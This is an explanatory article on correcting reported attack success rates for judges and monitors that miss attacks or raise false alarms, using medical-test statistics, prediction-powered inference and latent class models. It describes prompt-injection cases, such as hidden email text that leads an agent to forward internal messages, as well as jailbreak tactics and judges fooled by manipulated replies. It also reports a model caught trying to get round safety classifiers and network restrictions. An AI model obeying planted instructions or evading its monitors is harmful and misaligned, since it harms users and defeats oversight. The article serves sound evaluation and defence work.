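# Estimating true attack success rates when the safety monitor misses attacks

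## What a reported attack success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts against an AI system that achieve the attacker's goal. Developers and outside researchers measure it by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking the system. They use the result to compare models, to show that a safeguard works, or to rank methods of attack. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, labels each attempt a success or a failure. When the judge misses successful attacks, the reported rate falls, and a system that attackers often defeat can look secure.

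Much of this testing concerns jailbreaks, prompt injections and sabotage. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) will read while working. In an example from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an email contains hidden text telling the reader to forward the last month of internal messages. When a user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent forwards the messages. In a sabotage evaluation, the agent itself is the adversary, and the evaluator tests whether it can do harm, for instance by slipping a flaw into a program, while appearing to do its assigned task.

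### How a judge turns runs into a rate

An evaluator collects harmful requests or planted instructions, runs the system on each, and passes the record of each run to a judge, which labels it 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. The reported rate, p, is the average of these labels. For a chatbot, the record is a reply, and the simplest judge checks it against a list of refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it contains none of them. Other judges are classifiers trained on human-rated replies, or large language models that score the reply against a written rubric.

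The same attack can have a success rate near 100% or near zero, depending on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight jailbreaks against three open-weight models and scored the results in all three ways. One of the attacks translates the request into a language for which models have little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. With 50 requests on each model, phrase matching counted 144 successes out of 150 (96.0%), the trained classifier 94 (62.7%), and the language model with a rubric 4 (2.7%). Part of the gap arises because 31 of the 50 replies from one model, Vicuna, merely translated the request back into English. Phrase matching counts such a reply as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it doesn't help the attacker. On another attack, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, the rubric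 judge was more lenient than the classifier, finding 56 successes in 150 cases while the classifier found none. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. Finding that out requires independent labels for individual replies.

An agent leaves a longer record, and the judge has to decide which event in it counts as a successful attack. *MetaPI*, a 2026 method for building prompt injection tests, includes a case in which a user asks an agent to repair a small machine-learning program, and a planted comment tries to make the agent copy a system account file to another folder. A language model judges this case because success depends on the whole run. Over eight rounds of refining the attack, it rejected runs in which the agent only wrote the copy command into a file as a comment, or only checked that the target path did not exist. It accepted a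 run in which a command copied the file.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge from the definition of success it stands in for. The success criterion, s, is an ideal verdict, such as experts might reach when they apply a company's usage policy to a reply. The judge, J, stands in for s. Evaluators rarely have access to s during a test, but their conclusions are about s. The true attack success rate, α, is the probability that an attack succeeds according to s, and the judge's errors are the cases where J disagrees with s.

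An attack success rate can be misleading because its criterion is bad, even if the judge applies that criterion without error. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a criterion under which a reply is unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus", which would produce a rate that has nothing to do with safety. Reasonable criteria can also differ from one another. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defence on banking and office tasks from the prompt injection benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024), compares a strict criterion with a relaxed one. The strict criterion doesn't count money sent to the wrong account as a successful attack, while the relaxed one counts the attempt. For WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) distinguishes the share of runs in which the attacker diverts the agent at any point from the share in which the agent completes the attacker's task.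 Two such rates have different true values, so a gap between them doesn't indicate a faulty detector.

### Truth against verdict

Once the criterion is fixed, every run falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the attack truly succeeded and whether the detector flagged it. A detector is any judge or monitor that labels runs. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of successful attacks it flags, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of failed attacks it doesn't flag. Each cell shows the fraction of all runs that fall into it.

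| | Attack truly succeeded | Attack truly failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags the run** | Correct flag: Se·α | False alarm: (1 − Sp)(1 − α) |
| **Detector does not flag it** | Miss: (1 − Se)·α | Correct silence: Sp·(1 − α) |

The reported rate is the sum of the top row, because an evaluator who relies on the detector counts every flag as a success and cannot tell a correct flag from a false alarm. Averaged over many runs, therefore,

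p = Se·α + (1 − Sp)(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues derive the same equation for jailbreaks, with the machine-learning terms true positive rate for Se and false positive rate for 1 − Sp. It has one known quantity, p, and three unknown ones. Very different situations can fit the same p, as three imaginary tests of 1,000 runs each show:

| True rate α | Sensitivity | Specificity | Attacks that succeeded | Runs flagged | Successes missed | Reported rate p |
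|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 2% |
| 0% | any value | 0.98 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2% |

A reported attack success rate of 2% can come from an agent that falls to 2% of attacks under a perfect detector, or from one that falls to 20% under a detector that catches a tenth of the successes. It can also come from an agent that resists every attack, if the detector wrongly flags 2% of the failures. If the detector never raises a false alarm, the equation becomes p = Se·α, and a reported 2% is compatible with any true rate from 2% to 100%. More runs reduce the sampling error in p but leave the sensitivity unknown.

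A reported zero has the same weakness. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a comparison in which a persuasion-style jailbreak had a success rate of 0 on every model under a judge based on string matching, but as high as 43% under another judge. When few attacks succeed, false alarms can also outnumber real successes. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which manual inspection showed to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. If 5% of attempts truly succeed and the scorer is three times as likely to flag a success as a failure, only about 14% of its flags are correct.

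A judge can make two equally vulnerable systems appear to differ in safety even when its overall accuracy, the share of runs it labels correctly, is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems, A and B, each with α = 0.5. The judge labels 80% of runs from each correctly, but its expected reported rate is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B, so a reader would conclude that A is safer. The equation implies that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on A, which gives 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46, and a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 on B, which gives 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The judge misses more of the successful attacks on A and raises more false alarms on B, but its total error rate is the same for both.

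### Why a run may show no success

A run can end without a recorded success because the monitor missed a successful attack or because the attack failed. Attacks can fail in several ways, which differ greatly in what they show about the agent.

The attack may never have reached the agent. An injected instruction does nothing if the agent does not open the file that contains it, or if a fault in the test software leaves it out. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark in which such a fault left out 39 of 43 attacks. Runs in which the instruction never reached the agent still count as attacks in the denominator of the success rate.

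An attack may fail because the agent was incapable of doing what the attacker wanted. *AgentDojo* found that models which do poorly at ordinary tasks often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection diverts them. A weak model can therefore look secure, while a more capable successor may follow the same instruction and complete it. The test environment can also cause failures. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, some legitimate tasks referred to files that the environment did not contain, and the scoring attributed the resulting errors to the defence, as if it had blocked something.

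The agent may have resisted, which is what most readers take a low attack success rate to mean. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads a file of sample requests while writing documentation. The file contains an instruction, planted by the attacker, to enable remote access. The model identifies the instruction in its reasoning as a violation of its security constraints, declines it, and continues writing the documentation.

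Or the attack succeeded and the detector missed it.

Telling these apart requires examining individual runs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) did this for a group of office tasks where the attack success rate was 0% under every condition, even with no defence. The injected text appeared in the tool results, so it had reached the agent. The agent could achieve three of the six attack goals when asked directly, so inability could not explain the whole result. In the run that the paper describes, the agent read the injection, ignored it and answered the user's question about the calendar. The paper concludes that the 0% rate is real for that model and those tasks. It also notes that the tasks involved reading rather than acting, and it reports undefended success rates of 19% on banking tasks and 58% on messaging tasks.

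Some runs are hard to classify. In the trials in *Render Before Reading*, the recorded attack success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the default instructions was zero, but the records showed that the agent often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. It may not have recognised an attack, and it might have acted if the attacker had supplied the details. The researchers changed the system prompt to tell the agent that it had enough information to proceed, so that hesitation would not be mistaken for resistance to attacks.

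### The monitor as defence and as instrument

Many deployed agents work under a monitor, a detector that watches what the agent reads or does and can raise an alarm or block an action. Evaluators can use a monitor in two ways. They can treat it as a defence that is part of the system under test, and measure how many attacks get past the agent and the monitor together. They can also use it as a measuring instrument outside that system, and compute p from the labels it produces.

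Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 are a clear example of a monitor used as a defense. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, with and without probes that inspect tool results for injected instructions. The attempts succeeded 9.26% of the time without the probes and 2.05% of the time with them. Each figure is the attack success rate against a specified system, so the difference between them measures how much protection the probes add.

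A reported attack success rate can be too low when the same monitor both blocks attacks and counts the successful ones. Suppose that attackers would succeed in 30% of runs against an unguarded agent, and that the monitor recognises and blocks 80% of those successes. Attacks then succeed in the remaining 6% of runs. If the evaluator counts successes by the same monitor's alarms on the unblocked runs, the count is zero, because the monitor did not flag the attacks that got through. With a far worse monitor that recognises only 10% of the successes, attacks would succeed in 27% of runs, but the count would still be zero. In practice, the scoring pass may use a lower threshold or see more of the run, and may then catch some attacks that the blocking pass missed, but the evaluator is still using the monitor to look for its own misses.

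Even with a separate judge, an attack success rate can also hide a monitor that misses attacks, because the agent may refuse them itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted refusals by the guardrail, a filter placed in front of the model, separately from refusals by the model itself. They sent 100 harmful requests as images to one model behind each of two guardrails. The two systems refused 100 and 91 of the requests, but the guardrail that could read images produced 99 of the 100 refusals, while the one that could read only text produced none of the 91. A second model tended to answer such requests, so the difference between guardrails showed in its attack success rates, which were 60% with no guardrail, 2% with the one that could read images, and 59% and 61% with two that could not.

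Evaluators can keep the roles apart by recording more than one outcome per run. *ACEA* (2026), a system that sets attacking and defending models against each other, scores harm both in the target's raw output and in what the user would see after the defence has acted. The harness Shaw released logs each blocked action, so evaluators can distinguish an attack the defence stopped from one the agent never attempted. *Prismata* (2026), a defence for web agents, reports an average attack success rate of 0.7% and the share of attacks that the defence neutralised, 93.1%. On those averages, about 6% of attacks failed even though the defence had not removed or downgraded them.

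Guardrail models are also used as judges, though they are not well suited to it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) used the guardrail Llama Guard to label replies and had three people check a subset of the labels. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that another guardrail's verdicts differed by up to 40 points, in both directions, from those of a judge asked whether the reply carried out the harmful request. Guardrails are meant to recognise harmful content or intent, and a reply can show harmful intent without giving the attacker anything usable.

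A large part of the evidence about sabotage is sometimes that the monitor found none. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that automated monitoring of internal use "did not surface any instance" of overtly malicious actions or of long-term strategic deception. The same monitoring did catch the model trying to get round safety classifiers and network restrictions, in less than 0.01% of the completions it covered. This shows that the monitoring could detect some rule-breaking, but not how sensitive it was to careful, deliberate deception. It caught no examples of such deception that could be used to estimate that sensitivity.

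### One attempt and the best of many

Some published rates differ because they count different things. Although the name suggests a share of attacks, Chouldechova and colleagues observe that the rate in jailbreak studies is usually a share of goals, such as "obtain a guide to building a phishing website". A one-attempt rate is the share of goals that a single try achieves. A best-of-many rate counts a goal as achieved if any of K tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability α, the chance of at least one success is

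1 − (1 − α)^K.

With α = 0.01, this is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 tries comes from a study that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. The study reported a success rate of 89% for a method that samples 392 replies per request and 31% for a rival method that got one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. In their experiment, they gave Llama 2 7B Chat unaltered harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies highly variable, and the judge found at least one success for 83% of the requests. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored below 60% on that model.

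Real attack attempts are seldom equally difficult. In Anthropic's coding test, 9.26% of attempts on Claude Fable 5.1 without probes succeeded, and attacks succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 9.26% chance, 200 attempts on each scenario would almost certainly have broken all 40. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than others, so neither the success rate per attempt nor the share of scenarios broken can be calculated from the other alone.

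Repetition also changes the effect of the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts will, over 90 independent failures, report a success for about 60% of goals that no attack achieved. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that, for an attack that tries many variants of a prompt, a single flagged reply was very weak evidence that the attack had worked, and that the estimated success rates of several methods dropped considerably after correction for false flags. Repetition can reduce misses, since a judge that catches one success in ten at random will probably flag at least one of twenty successes. But if it misses a particular kind of attack every time, further attempts of that kind add nothing to the count. The equation for p still holds for a best-of-many rate, provided that Se and Sp describe the verdict on the whole set of attempts at a goal rather than on a single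 reply.

### The same problem in medicine

Epidemiologists face this problem whenever they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A run corresponds to a patient, a successful attack to the disease, the true attack success rate to the disease's prevalence, and the judge or monitor to the diagnostic test. Both fields use the terms sensitivity and specificity. To measure them, medical researchers compare the test with a reference standard, which is the best procedure available under reasonable conditions, and treat its result as the truth. The reference standard is often fallible, and for some diseases only an autopsy can settle the diagnosis. In AI evaluations, the usual candidate for a reference standard is careful human review.

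Five approaches try to recover α despite the errors. An evaluator can measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity on runs with known outcomes and use them to correct the reported rate. A latent class model infers both the hidden outcomes and the error rates from how often several detectors agree. A composite reference standard combines several verdicts by a fixed rule, such as counting any flag as a success. A random audit checks a sample of runs more closely, including runs that the detector did not flag. Finally, an evaluator can design the test so that a successful attack leaves a trace that a program can verify, such as a copied file or a payment to a particular account.

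## Correcting the reported rate with the judge's measured error rates

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can estimate the true attack success rate from any rate the judge reports. To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator has people label a set of runs as successes or failures and compares their labels with the judge's.

The correction is attractive mainly because it reduces human review. Reading the full record of an agent's run takes time and often expertise, while running the judge again takes little effort. If the judge's error rates don't depend on the system under test, they can be reused for any number of systems, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. A developer who tests twenty versions of a model against the same attacks then needs to collect human labels only once. If the judge changes, the developer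 can measure the new judge's error rates by running it on the same labeled set, without any further human labeling.

The share of successful attacks in the labelled set may also differ from the share in the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, given enough labels, this difference does not bias the corrected rate, provided that Se and Sp are the same in both sets. This is useful in security testing, because successful attacks are rare against a well-defended system and an evaluator may have to collect them from weaker ones. If Se and Sp change between systems, reusing them biases the result. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct.

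### Solving for the true rate

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment that now carries their names. Collecting the terms in α in the equation for the reported rate, p = Se·α + (1 − Sp)(1 − α), gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1)·α + (1 − Sp),

and solving for α gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

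α = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The numerator is the reported rate minus (1 − Sp), the rate the judge would report if every attack failed. The denominator, Youden's J, is the chance that the judge flags a success minus the chance that it flags a failure. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge with J = 0 flags successes and failures equally often, so its reported rate is the same whatever the true rate is. The formula then divides by zero, and the tutorial *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that no correction is possible because the verdicts carry no information about the true rate.

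*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes J as a slope. If one agent falls to 10% of attacks and another to 20%, a judge with J = 0.58 will on average report them 5.8 points apart. Dividing by J restores the gap to 10 points, but it also multiplies every error in the numerator by 1.7, or by 10 when J is 0.1.

Correcting a reported zero requires a measured sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge of transaction agents in production that recognised only about a fifth of failure patterns, and concluded that a judge rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. With such data, a limit can be calculated. If a judge flags none of 1,000 runs, the flagged rate p is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, and if the judge's sensitivity is known to be 0.2, the true rate α is below about 1.5%. The sensitivity must refer to the same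 unit as p. *Catching One in Five* measured sensitivity over failure patterns, but the judge's rate counted single conversation turns, so the paper's corrected rates are only illustrations.

### False alarms at low attack rates

Suppose a judge reports a 5% attack success rate. The corrected rate depends on its sensitivity and specificity as follows:

| Sensitivity | Sp = 1.00 | Sp = 0.98 | Sp = 0.95 |
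|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 8.3% | 5.2% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 3.4% | 0% |

With a sensitivity of 0.6 and no false alarms, the judge misses two in five successful attacks, and the correction raises a reported rate of 5% to 8.3%. If the judge also wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks, the false alarms nearly offset the misses and the corrected rate is 5.2%. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, false alarms alone explain the reported rate, and the corrected rate is zero however many successful attacks the judge misses. If it wrongly flags 6%, a specificity of 0.94, the formula returns −1.9%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that the formula often gives negative estimates. Software usually reports these as zero, which can make an agent look secure when the judge's specificity was badly measured.

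A small change in the specificity moves the estimate by (1 − α)/J times as much, and a small change in the sensitivity moves it by α/J times as much in the other direction. So at a true rate of 5%, an error of one point in the specificity shifts the estimate as much as an error of 19 points in the sensitivity. An evaluator who wants to correct for missed attacks therefore needs to know the judge's false alarm rate very precisely.

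An early COVID-19 survey in Santa Clara County, California, ran into the same difficulty. Of 3,330 people tested for antibodies, 50 were positive, or 1.5%. In the validation study, the test had given 2 false positives among 401 samples without antibodies, a rate of 0.5%. But so small a count is compatible with rates up to about 1.8%, which would account for every positive in the survey. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found the survey inconclusive for this reason, and varying the sensitivity between 80% and 95% made no difference. The survey's organisers had reweighted the positives to match the county's population, which raised the count from 50 to 94. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) included the uncertainty in the test's error rates and put the prevalence at 1.89%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 3.51%.

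### Measured error rates of jailbreak judges

Few jailbreak judges have a specificity high enough for this. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on 596 replies from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, using the majority vote of three people as the correct label. HarmBench's own trained classifier had a precision (the share of its flags that are correct) of 0.835 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.974. The other three judges were small open-weight language models given a short rubric, and their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

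Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six published judges on two other human-labelled sets, and ran the five that need a general language model on the same one. The best on both sets was JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. StrongReject, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, came second. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, did much worse. One of the sets, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 replies, of which people labelled 73 as successes. The missing sensitivities and specificities follow from the scores that Gao and Mu report:

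| Judge | Labelled set | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | HarmBench | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HarmBench | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| JADES | JailMeter-Eva | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| StrongReject | JailMeter-Eva | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| JailbreakBench | JailMeter-Eva | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

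People counted about 45% of Gao's 596 replies as successful attacks. The four judges would have reported 53%, 36%, 8% and 3%. Three of the judges are language models from 2024 with at most about seven billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so their results are weak evidence about a current frontier model with a careful rubric. They do show that a judge can greatly undercount attacks even when its flags are usually correct, as 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's were. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which corrects for false alarms but not for misses. Gao also found that deliberate manipulation could make every judge tested pass replies that were still harmful, so a judge's sensitivity measured on ordinary replies may be higher than its sensitivity on replies an adversary has manipulated.

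The HarmBench classifier misses very few successful attacks, but it would give a success rate of about 16% for a system that resisted every attack, because it wrongly flags some failed ones. Even JADES is too imprecise to estimate the true rate when the reported rate is 5%. Correcting that 5% with JADES's error rates on JailMeter-Eva gives 1.3%. On JailbreakQR, Mu's other dataset, JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks, and the same correction gives a rate below zero.

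Some of that difference comes from how the sets were built. JailMeter-Eva leaves out refusals, which are the easiest failures to recognise, so a judge's specificity should be higher on a test that includes them. JailbreakQR includes refusals, but it also has a partial success category, which Mu counts as success. The same paper introduced JADES and JailbreakQR, and Mu warns that the judge and the dataset may share assumptions about what a successful jailbreak is.

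### The width of the interval

The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from three samples: the n runs in the test, the m₀ labelled failures that give the specificity, and the m₁ labelled successes that give the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

Var(α) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + α²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Each term in the brackets is the sampling error of one of the three measured quantities, weighted by how strongly it affects the estimate. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate.

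For the judge with p = 5%, Se = 0.6 and Sp = 0.98, the corrected rate is 5.2%. If these values come from 1,000 test runs, 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes, the margin of error is ±5.1 points. Even an unlimited number of test runs would only reduce the margin to ±4.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. Keeping the 1,000 test runs but labelling 1,000 failures instead of 100 would reduce it to ±2.9 points.

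When most attacks fail, successes are scarce, and the number of labelled successes limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate the true rate, however many failures they label. Suppose the judge never raises a false alarm, so that α = p/Se, and that it has caught 6 of 10 labelled successes. Its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.88, so a reported 5% could mean a true rate of 5.7% to 19%. If it has caught 60 of 100, the range for the true rate is 7.2% to 10.1%. At a true rate of 8.3%, an evaluator who labels runs at random has to read about 120 of them to find ten successes and about 1,200 to find a hundred.

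If the evaluator can choose the mix, Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a pilot set of about ten runs of each kind and then dividing the remaining effort so that

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1)·√[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]·m₁.

In the example, this means about four labelled failures for each labelled success. The rule assumes both error rates are small, so it is only approximate for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.6.

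Some of the older intervals are unreliable with small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly, and that three common alternatives treat the sensitivity and specificity as if they were known exactly. Lee and colleagues use an interval that adds one correct and one wrong verdict to each labelled group, so that a judge with no errors in twenty runs is not treated as perfect. They tested it in simulations with 1,000 test runs and 200 labelled runs, for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at all 21 true rates they tried. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the rates tested.

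### Whether the judge is worth using

An evaluator who has paid for human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of labelled runs that people called successes. With m labels drawn at random, that estimate has a variance of α(1 − α)/m. Lee and colleagues compare it with using the same m labels to measure the judge, which then scores an unlimited number of runs. They prove that, when m is large, the corrected judge has the smaller variance exactly when

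α(1 − α) ≥ [ (1 − α)·Sp(1 − Sp) + α·Se(1 − Se) ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge cannot help at any true rate unless both exceed about 0.854. When both are 0.90, it helps if the true rate is between 17% and 83%, and when both are 0.95, it helps between 6% and 94%. To help at a true rate of 5%, both must reach 0.96, and at 1% they must reach 0.99. The judge therefore helps least at low true rates, which developers of well-defended systems most want to measure.

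A judge that misses many attacks can still satisfy the condition if it almost never raises a false alarm. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and perfect specificity gives a better estimate than the human labels alone at any true rate up to a third. But at a true rate of 5%, its specificity must be at least about 0.995. If its specificity is 0.98, as in the earlier example, the evaluator would get a better estimate by discarding the judge's verdicts and counting the human labels.

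Lee and colleagues tested seven current judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where the judge predicts which of two replies a person preferred. None met the condition, although the stronger models came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier task of the same kind. Both tasks test preferences, on which people often disagree, and a judge might do better or worse at recognising a successful attack.

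The theorem assumes that all the labels are used to estimate a single rate. An evaluator measuring twenty systems would need twenty sets of labels without the judge, but only one set to correct the judge's results if its error rates are the same on every system. Using the judge can therefore require fewer labels across many systems even when it requires more for one. However, any error in the measured specificity would push all twenty corrected rates in the same direction.

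### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, also combines many judge verdicts with a few human labels, but it does not estimate sensitivity or specificity. It has four steps:

1. The judge labels all the runs.
2. The evaluator draws a random sample of m runs, and people label them.
3. On that sample, the evaluator subtracts the human success rate from the judge's. The difference is the judge's average error.
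4. The evaluator subtracts this error from the judge's rate on the remaining runs.

Suppose the judge flags 5% of 10,000 runs. In a random sample of 200 further runs, it flags 9 (4.5%), while people find 16 successful attacks (8%). The judge's rate is 3.5 points too low on the sample, so the PPI estimate is 8.5%. The estimate is correct on average even if the judge is very poor, because the labelled sample has the same mixture of misses and false alarms as the 10,000 runs. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that each additional run the judge scores makes the estimate more precise without adding bias.

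The evaluator does not need to know why the judge errs to correct for its errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a judge of written feedback agrees well with people overall but favours longer texts. Its raw scores show no benefit from a feature that makes the feedback plainer and shorter. The corrected scores show that the feature helps, even though nobody has identified the judge's preference for length.

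PPI++, a refinement of PPI, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the judge. It starts with the sample's success rate according to the human labels, then adds λ times the difference between the judge's rate on the unlabelled runs and its rate on the sample. In the example, that is 8% + λ·(5% − 4.5%). Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1, and λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. This λ approaches zero as the judge approaches guessing.

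Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator for every imperfect judge that does better than chance, and that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI. Their formulas give these 95% margins for a true rate of 5%, a judge with Se = 0.6 and Sp = 0.98, 200 randomly chosen human labels and an unlimited number of judged runs:

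| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| PPI | ±2.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±2.4 points |

The differences are larger for weaker judges. When Chen and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also used two judges to predict which replies people preferred in comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. These judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and a tenth of the data had human labels. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen, which leaves almost any rate possible.

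All of these comparisons draw the labelled runs at random from the data under test, so they don't show the benefit of being able to reuse the judge's measured error rates on new data with the Rogan–Gladen estimator. PPI can fail badly without such a random sample. Suppose half the attacks in a labelled set succeeded, and the judge again has Se = 0.6 and Sp = 0.98. The judge reports a success rate of 31% on that set, which is 19 points too low. On a new system with a true rate of 5%, a judge with the same Se and Sp reports 4.9%. PPI adds the 19 points and estimates 23.9%, while Rogan–Gladen recovers the 5%.

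Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator when it has to use labels from one system to estimate the rate of another, because the only λ that removes the bias is then 1/J. The wide intervals therefore come from reusing labels, whichever formula the evaluator starts from. An evaluator who can label a random sample of every test gets a more precise answer from PPI++. Otherwise, the evaluator has to divide by J and needs a judge with very few false alarms for the corrected rate to be of much use.

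## Estimating the rate from several judges without any true labels

The corrections described so far need human labels and assume those labels are correct, but a latent class model can work without any. An evaluator runs several judges on the same attacks and records which runs each judge flags. The model uses the pattern of agreement to estimate how many attacks succeeded and how often each judge errs. "Latent" refers to the true outcome, which nobody observes.

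Suppose one judge flags 20% of runs and another flags 18%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both flag 3.6% of runs. If they both flag 11.4%, something about the runs is making the judges agree, and under the model's assumptions it is whether the attack succeeded.

### The two-class model

Each run belongs to one of two classes, success or failure, and produces a pattern of verdicts. With three judges, the probability that judges 1 and 2 flag a run and judge 3 does not is

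P(1,1,0) = α·Se₁·Se₂·(1 − Se₃) + (1 − α)·(1 − Sp₁)·(1 − Sp₂)·Sp₃.

The first term covers successful attacks that judges 1 and 2 catch and judge 3 misses. The second term covers failed attacks on which only judges 1 and 2 raise a false alarm. Every other pattern has a probability of the same form, with Se for a judge that flags a success, 1 − Se for one that misses it, and so on.

Multiplying the judges' probabilities in this way is correct only under conditional independence. Among successful attacks, the fact that one judge missed a run must tell nothing about whether another judge missed it, and the same must hold for false alarms among failed attacks. The verdicts of judges i and j then have the covariance

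Cov(vᵢ, vⱼ) = α(1 − α)·Jᵢ·Jⱼ,

where J is again Se + Sp − 1. All agreement beyond chance comes from the hidden outcome, so its size carries information about α. Without this assumption the verdicts no longer determine a single answer, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out, and medical statisticians rarely think it valid for clinical tests, according to Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*.

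### How many judges it takes

With K judges, the model has 2K + 1 unknowns: the true rate, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The judges can produce 2ᴷ patterns of verdicts. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so only 2ᴷ − 1 of them are independent.

| Judges | Possible patterns | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
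| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

Two judges on one set of runs are too few to determine the true rate. The rates of 20%, 18% and 11.4% above fit a true rate of 20% if both judges raise some false alarms and miss some successes. They fit a true rate of 31.6% equally well if neither judge ever raises a false alarm, and 10.6% if neither ever misses a success. More runs would not help to choose between these three true rates.

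Three judges are just enough to estimate the rate, but they leave no spare frequencies for checking whether the model fits the observed patterns. That check requires at least four judges.

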